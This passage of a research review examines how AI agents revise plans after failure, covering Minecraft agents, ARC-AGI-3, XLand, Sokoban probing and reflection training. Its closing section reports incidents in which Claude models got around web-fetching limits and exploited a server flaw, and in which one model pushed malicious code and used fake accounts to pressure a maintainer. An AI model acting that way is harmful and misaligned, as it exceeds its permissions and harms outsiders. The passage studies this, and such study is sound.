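Lee and colleagues ran their main test in a text version of Minecraft in which the controller never fails, so every failure comes from a mistaken belief. They changed the ingredients some items require, the actions that produce those items, or both. At the strongest setting, the agent's starting knowledge was enough to obtain 9 of the goal items, down from 16 under the ordinary rules.

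The table gives the share of 67 goal items whose requirements the agent had exactly right after 3,000 steps, averaged over 15 runs. "Program" means the elimination method, and "model" means that the language model corrected itself.

| Corrects requirements | Corrects actions | Ordinary rules | Recipes altered | Actions altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
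| Program | Model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Program | Nothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model | Program | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | Program | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

When the program corrected both kinds of belief, changing the rules made no difference. When the language model corrected the beliefs about actions, changing the actions lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.12, no better than with no correction of actions at all. An agent with the right ingredients that picked at random among the three actions would find the correct one within ten tries about 98% of the time, so the model must have kept repeating actions that had already failed.

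The prompt may have encouraged this. It includes a sample diagnosis that the agent cannot smelt a wooden pickaxe and should craft it instead. That is true in ordinary Minecraft, but the researchers used the same prompt in the altered worlds, where such advice could be wrong. A fairer test would have used examples unrelated to the altered rules.

The model did somewhat better at correcting requirements. Its accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.30 when the recipes changed, while accuracy without any correction of requirements fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Its corrections therefore added 4 percentage points under the ordinary rules and 17 points, or about 11 items, under the altered ones. Lee and colleagues call the model's self-correction ineffective, which seems too strong for this part of the result. In a simpler cooking game, an agent that relied on such corrections succeeded 75% of the time, compared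 with 9% for one that could not correct its beliefs and 100% for XENON.

These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, not from the most capable models available. A much stronger model might do the same elimination in its own reasoning, since the method amounts to ruling out what has already failed.

These experiments also don't show that XENON's language model reasons flexibly about means and ends. The system as a whole revises its beliefs when evidence from the world contradicts them, but people wrote the program that does most of the revising, and they designed it for a world where every obstacle is a wrong action or a missing item. If iron ore could be mined only at night, for example, XENON would have nowhere to record that.

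Elimination is also slow when the controller is unreliable. In two versions of Minecraft with imperfect controllers, XENON's accuracy was about 0.6 and 0.9, while the self-correcting agent's was about 0.4 in both. In the harder version, 12 goal items depended on something the model had invented. XENON learned the correct requirements for an average of 0.33 of them, and the other agents learned none.

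### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 original games, 25 of them public, that have no stated rules. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of familiar objects. In the official tests, they tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what it has to do to win.

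Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished.

If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is roughly

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%. The official tests also stop an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a person. These rules penalize blind trial and error, and the designers rejected levels, apart from some opening ones, that random moves would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can compare many plans in its reasoning before it tries one.

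When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models tested, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

### How the early models got stuck

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

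Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to reproduce a picture. Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured the paint, but it never put the two together as a means of reproducing the picture.

The models also mistook the new games for versions of ones they remembered, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and used their actions to test rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as though it were Breakout. In Minecraft, a model can fix a familiar problem from memory and appear to be reasoning, but in these games memory hindered the models.

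The clearest failure to revise a belief followed a success in a game called ka59. Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus tried to fill each target by clicking on it, and it never recovered. ARC Prize concludes that models carry such misconceptions forward unless something makes them check why they won.

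### What the models could remember

Some of these failures came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official setup at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and some brief notes, but in long games it lost the oldest moves too. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

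OpenAI reran the model, keeping its reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. An agent has trouble revising a plan when it can't remember the reasons for it, so the low early scores understate how well the models could revise their beliefs. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

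ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has since reported results from two setups. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Its scores with the adapter were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

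The comparison is somewhat relevant to verbal diagnosis because the standard setup makes the model depend on what it writes down. GPT-6 Astra's notes precisely recorded the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the remaining moves, in a compact code that the model had invented for the game. The model still did much better when it also kept its reasoning, so the notes probably left out something useful. The adapter's handling of long conversations could explain part of the difference.

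By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. The 100% score came from the adapted setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but that score probably also comes from an adapted setup.

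### What the scores show about revising a plan

The high scores are much better evidence of flexible reasoning than recovery from a failure in ordinary Minecraft. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then choose actions that achieve it. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Blind retrying could not produce that result, and the model could not have remembered a recipe because it had never seen the games.

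However, the scores don't measure recovery from failure separately. A model that guesses the rules correctly at once has little to revise, and it gets the same score as a model that starts with a wrong theory and quickly drops it. Lower scores are even harder to interpret. A model could score about 70% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching people in most games and scoring zero in the rest.

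ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own programs. In the record of one maze game, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat and a model of the guards that patrol the maze, and it used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. By making this comparison, an agent can discover that its theory is wrong before the error makes it fail the level.

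Other researchers built this kind of check into the scaffold. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model has to write the rules of the game as a program and test the program against everything that has happened so far. When a prediction fails, the model revises both the program and its plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official setup and 95.35% with this scaffold. Some of the gain came from retrying, since the researchers reran games with scores below 80 using more reasoning and kept the better result. But the size of the improvement suggests that the model could revise its beliefs fairly well when the scaffold made it test them. In XENON, the scaffold makes most of the revisions instead of the model.

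A scaffold that works on some games may fail on others. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The foundation therefore keeps most of its games private and designed them to differ from the public ones. Entrants can also build systems specifically for the benchmark. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

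Training can also make new games more familiar to a model. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on its own correct solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A model trained on many small grid games might recognise common mechanics, such as pushing or mirroring, and have less to discover. It would still have to find out which of these mechanics a private game uses and what the goal is.

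Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had long argued for, and asks how robust this ability is. ARC-AGI-3 can test this only in part because its games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single failure is reliable evidence that a belief is wrong. In Minecraft with a clumsy controller, or at work with an unreliable website, an action can also fail by chance, so the agent has to decide whether a failure means that its belief is wrong.

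### Changes partway through

ARC-AGI-3 includes a mild version of the case where the rules an agent has learned no longer hold. According to *VISTA* (2026), the levels of a game share their basic mechanics, but later ones add objects, layouts or constraints, so the agent has to keep what it has learned and adapt it. On the first level of the game ar25, Opus 4.7 worked out that objects moved as mirror images of each other. On the second level, the player could also move the mirror's axis. Opus discovered this at step 227, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. GPT-6.2's perfect score means it coped with every such addition in the games it played.

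An added rule is easier for an agent to handle than a reversed one, because what the agent already knows remains true. When a rule is reversed, an action that has always worked begins to fail, and the agent has to decide how much weight to give its past successes.

XENON's counting method would be slow to adapt to a reversed rule. Suppose the agent has successfully crafted an item 20 times, and then researchers change the rules so that the item must be smelted. XENON rules out an action only when its failures exceed its successes by two, so it would keep trying to craft the item until it had failed 22 times, or 102 times after 100 successes. Dickinson's rats also became less sensitive to outcomes with long training, though XENON's persistence would come from simple arithmetic. A language model that reads a record of recent events might switch after one or two failures. Researchers could measure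 this by reversing a rule after a few successes in some runs and after many in others, then counting the failures before the agent changes its plan.

The Codex agent in *Blind to What They Can Fix* also faced changed conditions, but it was restoring a result that was still its goal, whereas in a devaluation test the result loses its value.

Neither XENON's tests nor ARC-AGI-3 changes the goal partway through. The goal in an ARC-AGI-3 level is always to win, and in XENON's planning tests the researchers choose an item at the start of each run. Switching the goal halfway through a XENON run would reveal little about its language model, because the program that works backwards through the graph would produce a new list.

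A better way to test this is with a game in which the model makes its own plan. Arghal and colleagues' grid, which has a key and a locked door, could be used if the researchers opened the door in full view of the agent after it had set off for the key. An agent that wanted the key only to open the door should then turn around and head for the goal, unless the key was on its way.

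## Comparisons with reinforcement-learning policies that do not use language

The key-and-door test needs no language, so researchers could also run it on a policy that was trained only on reward and cannot read or write. Many people would expect such a policy to keep heading for the key, because fetching keys earned it reward in training. If they are right, the recoveries of language-model agents are new. But if trained policies can also change course when circumstances change, an agent can pursue an outcome flexibly without writing a plan or a diagnosis. The objection from habit would then be weaker even for agents trained only on reward.

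### Why trained policies looked inflexible

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier reinforcement learning had produced agents that could compete with top professionals at complex games. Many of these agents coped with new maps, starting positions and opponents, but their goal stayed the same in training and testing, and changing it could make them fail catastrophically. CLIPort learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, but it failed in a similar way, never succeeding on a task outside its training.

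This inflexibility partly follows from the design. If a network never receives its goal as an input, changing the goal doesn't change its inputs, so it acts as before until someone retrains it.

Retraining can take a lot of experience. To adapt an already capable agent to a new task, Stooke and colleagues trained it for another 100 million steps. This took about half an hour of computing, but would be about five months of play at the game's normal speed. Agents trained on the same tasks from scratch often failed completely.

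Any plans a trained policy has are also hard to see, because it outputs only key presses or joint movements. DEPS writes out each step with its materials and tools, so a reader can see, for example, that the agent has forgotten to include sticks. But this only makes it easier for people to check for a plan. A policy may have a plan that nobody has found, and a language model's written explanation may have little to do with what it does next.

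### New goals in XLand

Stooke and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave the agent its goal as an input and kept changing the goal. Their environment, XLand, generates 3D worlds that contain cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A goal is a combination of simple relations, and there may be more than one way to satisfy it:

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3)$$

Each $\phi$ is true or false at a given moment. If $\phi_1$ means holding a purple sphere, $\phi_2$ being near a yellow sphere and $\phi_3$ seeing an opponent, the agent must be near the yellow sphere while either holding the purple one or seeing the opponent. The agent receives the goal in this formal code rather than in sentences. During training it earns reward for every moment the goal holds, but it cannot see the reward while it plays.

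The final agent earned some reward in every task kept out of its training, except those that were impossible for people too. This standard is lenient, since satisfying the goal for a moment is enough, but an agent that had only memorised its training games would have been very unlikely to meet it.

Three recorded episodes are more informative about means and ends. In one, the goal offered three options, and the agent set off to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view, and the network's estimate of the value of another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply. The agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The researchers had built in some of this flexibility by designing the network to estimate the value of each option separately.

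In another episode, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it. In training, the upper floors had always been accessible. The agent looked around for a ramp, then began throwing objects about. When one slab landed against the upper floor, the agent froze it in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a hidden ramp, or because it had learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it was stuck.

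The agents' training makes the second interpretation plausible. To encourage exploration, the researchers rewarded early generations for making a goal true, then false, then true again, and later generations learned partly by copying earlier ones. An agent with this history could throw objects around out of habit. Freezing the slab at the right moment and climbing it is harder to explain this way, but a single successful episode could have been luck.

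In the third episode, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the black and yellow ones, but those two were apart. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute before it happened on a correct arrangement, then stopped. Because it could not see the reward, it must have recognised from the scene that it could stop. Language-model agents often rely on the scaffold to determine when they can stop.

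The agent's abilities depended on the range of its training. The researchers chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage. In one comparison, removing this selection lowered a measure of performance on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%.

### Learning hidden rules over repeated trials

XLand's first agents had to cope with new goals in a world whose workings they had already learned. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added rules that could be partly or fully hidden, so the agent might have to discover them. For instance, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both.

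The Adaptive Agent, AdA, played each task several times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each time. The world reset between trials, but the agent kept its memory, and its weights stayed fixed throughout the test. It received its previous action and reward as inputs, so it could learn from failure without any description of what had gone wrong.

The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had not trained on, and its score improved with more trials on over 80% of them. They counted only the score on the last trial. An agent that learned nothing would do no better on its last trial than on its first, so AdA's improvement cannot come from the number of attempts alone. This makes the result stronger evidence than many of those for language-model agents.

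In a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations in its first trials, then collected the right objects more and more directly. The researchers call its early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". This improvement could still come from simple memory, because the objects return to the same places after each reset, so an agent that finds the right combination by accident can repeat it. XENON's elimination of failed actions in Minecraft is similar to AdA's behaviour, except that people wrote XENON's method and AdA learned its own.

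People and AdA improved at a similar rate over repeated trials on 30 hand-designed tasks, though the comparison is rough because the people reported lag in the game. AdA also failed a few tasks that people could solve. In one, the agent had to use an object as a tool to move another, which XLand's training tasks very rarely require. Critics of trained policies would predict this kind of failure, though AdA could already handle far more than a single game.

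AdA's quick adaptation also came after 100 billion steps of training. Even if each step was a single frame, that is more than a century of play at the game's 30 frames a second. A language model likewise learns from an enormous amount of data before it can replan within a conversation. In both cases, long training produced a network that can adjust quickly without changing its weights. AdA needed a suitable memory to do this, since a standard recurrent network of similar size, which has a more limited memory, did not adapt.

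### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Neither XLand study shows directly whether the agent formed a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

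The network was model-free, meaning its developers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions and no procedure for searching through possible moves. It had a memory with a position for each square of the grid, and it updated this memory three times before each move. It trained on 250 million moves.

The researchers suspected that the network recorded two things about each square: whether the player would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether the player would next push a box off it and in which direction. They trained linear probes to read these predictions from the network's memory. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

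The paths also changed in ways that look like planning. In one puzzle, the network first marked out a short, unworkable route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. It seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses as the readable plans emerged.

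But a probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered them. For a square at position $(x, y)$, they changed the memory $m_{x,y}$ to

$$m'_{x,y} = m_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the pattern that the probe associates with a particular prediction, such as "the player will never step here". They built puzzles that the player could solve by either a short or a long route, and left to itself the network took the short one. They then added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route, and a direction pattern to one square to point the network towards the long one. In other puzzles they did the same with the route of a box.

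An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 puzzles of each kind, with controls in which the researchers added random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer of the network altered | Player takes long route | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
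| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers blocked the short route in the network's memory and marked only the start of the long one. The network worked out the rest and solved the puzzle. It behaved as if the short route had closed, although nothing on the board had changed. The evidence is strongest in the third layer. In the other layers, random patterns sometimes had the same effect, and the results varied greatly between random patterns.

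This is a more direct test than most researchers have run on the written diagnoses of language-model agents. It shows that the stored plan influences the network's actions, whereas a language-model agent's successful recovery does not show that its explanation influenced what it did. It is weaker evidence about how agents respond to failure, because moves in Sokoban always have the expected effect and the network mostly revised its plans before acting on them. The closest it comes to testing a blocked route is a set of examples in which walls appeared or disappeared during a puzzle and the network changed its plan in response.

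The network may also have had an easier task than most because its memory had the same layout as the board, which suits plans made of arrows on squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Even so, their result contradicts the claim that training by reward alone produces only learned habits.

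### Diamonds in Minecraft

People often compare language-model planners with trained policies by their success at obtaining a diamond in Minecraft. Wang and colleagues gave these figures when they published DEPS in 2023:

| Agent | Success rate | How it learned | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 0.59% | Language-model planner with a controller trained by imitation | 10 minutes of play |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning agents | About 0.1% | Reinforcement learning with rewards designed for the game | 15 minutes |
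| VPT | 20% | Imitation of about 70,000 hours of human play, then reinforcement learning | 20 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | 2% | Reinforcement learning from scratch | Blocks easier to break |

OpenAI's VPT is far ahead of DEPS, so comparing DEPS only with DreamerV3 makes the gap look small. Some of VPT's lead may come from its longer time limit. Two separate 10-minute runs of DEPS would find at least one diamond about 1.2% of the time. One 20-minute run should do better because the agent keeps the tools it has made, but it would have to do much better to reach VPT's 20%.

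The figures are weak evidence of which agent reasons best about means and ends. Many of DEPS's failures came from clumsy digging. The same planner succeeded 1.84% of the time with a different controller and version of the game, and 50% of the time in a text version that needs no controller. VPT's training included thousands of hours of people making pickaxes in the right order, so it could have learned the order as a routine. No agent was tested with a changed recipe, or with a missing tool that it could replace with something else.

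Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Nature, 2025) that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a prepared sequence of easier tasks. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, whereas researchers usually have to retune a reinforcement-learning algorithm for each new domain.

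DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and trains its policy on sequences that the network predicts. It got its first diamond in Minecraft after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Scientific American (2025) reports a shorter figure from Hafner, about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human player. A language model that has read that mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe does not have to learn this through days of play.

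The successor, Dreamer 4, learns without practising in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a world model on recorded play. They then taught a policy to imitate the recorded actions and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning from recordings alone. It did better than the version of VPT trained only on recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. According to the paper's project page, it also outperformed imitation agents built on general vision-language models, which learn from both images and text.

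Dreamer 4's imagined practice takes place during training. When it plays, its policy chooses actions from what it has already learned, so training with a model of consequences does not show that it compares consequences as it acts. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguished a training process that adapts to the effects of actions from the finished policy. To find out whether Dreamer 4 plans while it plays, researchers would need to examine its internal workings, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network, or change the game's rules and see how it responds.

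### Rewarding a useful diagnosis

The contrast between language models and policies trained by reinforcement learning has also become less clear because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve how language models respond to failure. In some cases, models learn to respond better without being rewarded specifically for it. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which began to notice and correct mistakes partway through its reasoning.

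Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, rewarded the diagnosis itself. Their method works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in front of it.
4. If the second answer is right, the training algorithm rewards the words of the reflection, and nothing else.

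The algorithm compares several reflections on failures. If the model writes four and one leads to a correct second answer, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful reflection scores 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes reflections like the successful one more likely and reflections like the others less likely. A reflection that makes no difference will sometimes earn a reward because the retry would have worked anyway, but these chance rewards should average out over many comparisons.

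In one of the tasks, Countdown, the model has to make a target number from three or four others. Given 4, 73, 4 and 23, for example, it can make 76 as $4 \times (4 \times 23 - 73)$. The other task is to call the right software function with the right values. The table shows the results for four of the ten combinations of model and task. The repair rate, calculated from the other columns, is the share of first-attempt failures that the second attempt fixed.

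| Model and task | Before training: first try, second try | Repair rate | After training: first try, second try | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0%, 10.2% | 4% | 34.9%, 45.0% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7%, 38.0% | 9% | 41.6%, 50.3% | 15% |
| Qwen2-7B, function calls | 66.4%, 69.4% | 9% | 72.2%, 77.3% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calls | 64.9%, 70.9% | 17% | 68.7%, 74.9% | 20% |

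The repair rate rose in all ten cases, but the models also did better on their first attempts, before any reflection. The smallest model in the table improved most, with its first-attempt success rate rising from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the model's reasoning in general. The model may also have learned about the task itself, because a reflection on a failed Countdown problem can include arithmetic or a reminder of the rules.

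This makes the higher repair rate hard to interpret, because a model that has become better at Countdown would also do better if it simply tried again. The experiment did not include a trained model that retried without a reflection, or one that received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on its answers.

### With and without reflection during training

Zhang and Shou (2026) come closer to the missing comparison in *ReGRPO*. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, to use tools such as web search and image analysis. Some versions received reinforcement learning only on their actions, while others also learned to write reflections. The structured reflections had to name one of four types of error, quote evidence from the tool's output and propose a fix. The table gives the share of correct answers on two sets of tool-use tasks, GTA and GAIA.

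| Training | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs | 53.9% | 17.0% |
| Imitation that includes errors, reflections and corrections | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without reflection | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with free-form reflection | 65.3% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with structured reflection | 67.7% | 23.4% |

On GTA, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on actions. Free-form reflection added less than one percentage point, which is at most two of GTA's 229 tasks, and requiring structured reflection added a little over two more points. Reflection made a larger relative difference on GAIA, where the model has to work through documents and ordinary reinforcement learning gained only two points.

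Even these small differences cannot be attributed to reflection alone, because the versions began with different training examples. The version without reflection began by imitating successful runs, while the versions with it began with 16,552 examples in which GPT-4o had explained a failure. Some of their advantage may come from having seen errors corrected. The comparison of free-form with structured reflection has less of this problem, since both began with the same kind of examples.

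In one of these examples, the agent must estimate the calories in a smoothie pictured beside a cutting board, but it asks the image tool about the fruit and utensils on the table. The tool describes these irrelevant objects accurately. The reflection classifies the error as a shift in focus, quotes the words about the cutting board, and proposes asking what is in the glass. This is a sensible repair to a failure that produced no error message. However, the researchers created the mistake by altering a correct action, and GPT-4o wrote the diagnosis.

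The agent reflects when a fixed rule triggers it, not when it chooses to. The rule triggers a reflection if a tool reports an error or returns nothing, or if the model's confidence in its action falls below its average so far. It allows at most one reflection per step. The reward includes a small penalty for long reflections, which encourages the model to write only as much as it needs.

### Flexible pursuit or a rewarded routine

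A model trained in this way might learn to work out what went wrong, or it might learn a routine that usually follows an error, such as naming an error type, quoting a line and trying the next most common fix. Both would earn reward. If 45% of the failures in training involve a wrong value in a tool call, as they do in Zhang and Shou's examples, a model that always checks the values first will do fairly well without much diagnosis.

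In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, a reflection earns reward if the next attempt succeeds, whether or not the reflection is true. DEPS made its furnace after wrongly concluding that it had no crafting table, and this false explanation would have earned full reward under the same scheme. Training may therefore make explanations more useful to the agent without making them more accurate about why it failed. Usefulness is the better sign of means-end reasoning, but people who read the explanations to monitor an agent need them to be true.

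Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, give a reason to train models to judge their own progress. They asked two models to judge, before each action in a WebShop task, how much of the task was complete. The success rate of a DeepSeek model fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and that of GPT-5.1 from 42.8% to 36.3%. When the models first saw examples with progress ratings written after the outcome was known, their success rates rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random ratings gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so some of the benefit came from seeing examples of any kind.

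They then trained smaller models with a reward for progress. After each run, the model looks back and rates how complete the task was at each step, from 0 to 1. If $p_t$ is the rating at step $t$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the reward, the rewards for progress over a run of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \beta\,(p_{t+1} - p_t) = \beta\,(p_T - p_1)$$

The total depends only on the first and last ratings, while the ratings in between determine which steps get the credit. Success on WebShop rose by 6 to 12 points over the baseline training method, depending on model size. But the model writes the ratings that set part of its own reward, so it could learn to describe its work as steady progress. It should do this less in runs that clearly failed, because it knows the outcome. Ma and colleagues also found that the trained model's ratings during a run were much better at distinguishing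 runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. A model that always reported progress would not produce this result.

XLand suggests that the variety of training matters more than whether the agent uses language. A model that practises on a few kinds of failure can get by with a few fixed responses, but these become less useful as the failures become more varied. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on varied failures. They collected 24,510 real error messages from software tools, sorted them into eight families, and inserted such errors at random during training. The tasks came from hundreds of simulated services, and in some training examples a user interrupted to correct the agent. The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent scored higher than strong competing methods on tests of tool use, including one with unreliable tools.

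An agent could still learn eight routines for eight families. To check for this, researchers could hold back one family during training and test the agent on it, as DeepMind held back tasks in XLand. They could also make a familiar remedy stop working. For example, a tool that used to work on the second try could now fail until the agent supplies a different file. An agent with a routine would keep retrying, while one that chooses actions for their outcomes should stop after a few failures and look for what has changed, whether it learned from text, reward or both.

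## Observations of deployed agents that meet obstacles

Deployed agents also meet obstacles that no experimenter planned. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a harmless case. Willison, a software developer, asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, why a scrollbar had appeared in a web application, told it to look at the code the application depended on, and left. A few minutes later, the agent was opening windows in Firefox and then Safari to look at the fault on screen. Willison had not mentioned a browser and had been fairly sure that the agent couldn't operate one this way.

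Nothing in the request suggested using the browser, so the agent probably chose it because it would help find the fault. But nobody reran the agent under other conditions, so we can't tell whether it used the browser because reading the code had failed or would have used it anyway. Most reports on deployed agents have this weakness. The most informative cases are those that investigators later replayed with changes, and these happen to be cases where something went wrong.

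### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that a site had placed behind a token or a fee, and getting around limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

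The four kinds differ in how strongly they support replanning. When a tool refuses to fetch a page and the agent gets the same page another way, it has substituted one means for another. Submitting a form that it should have left alone is a bad decision, but the agent may not have been blocked first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of the forms contained an invented tip to the police.

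Even in the clear cases of substitution, the agent may have used a workaround it learned from its training text, since programmers often complain online about access limits and others reply with ways around them. The agent still connected the workaround to the data it was trying to get. As evidence of flexible means-end reasoning, these cases are therefore about as strong as an ordinary recovery in Minecraft, and much weaker than success in a game with unknown rules.

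Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### A hacking test with no way in

More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, the flag. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

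In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had set the task up wrongly, so it had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more creative and transgressive approaches. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear before the incident that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The exercise was therefore an accidental replanning experiment in which every permitted approach failed and the only correct response was to give up.

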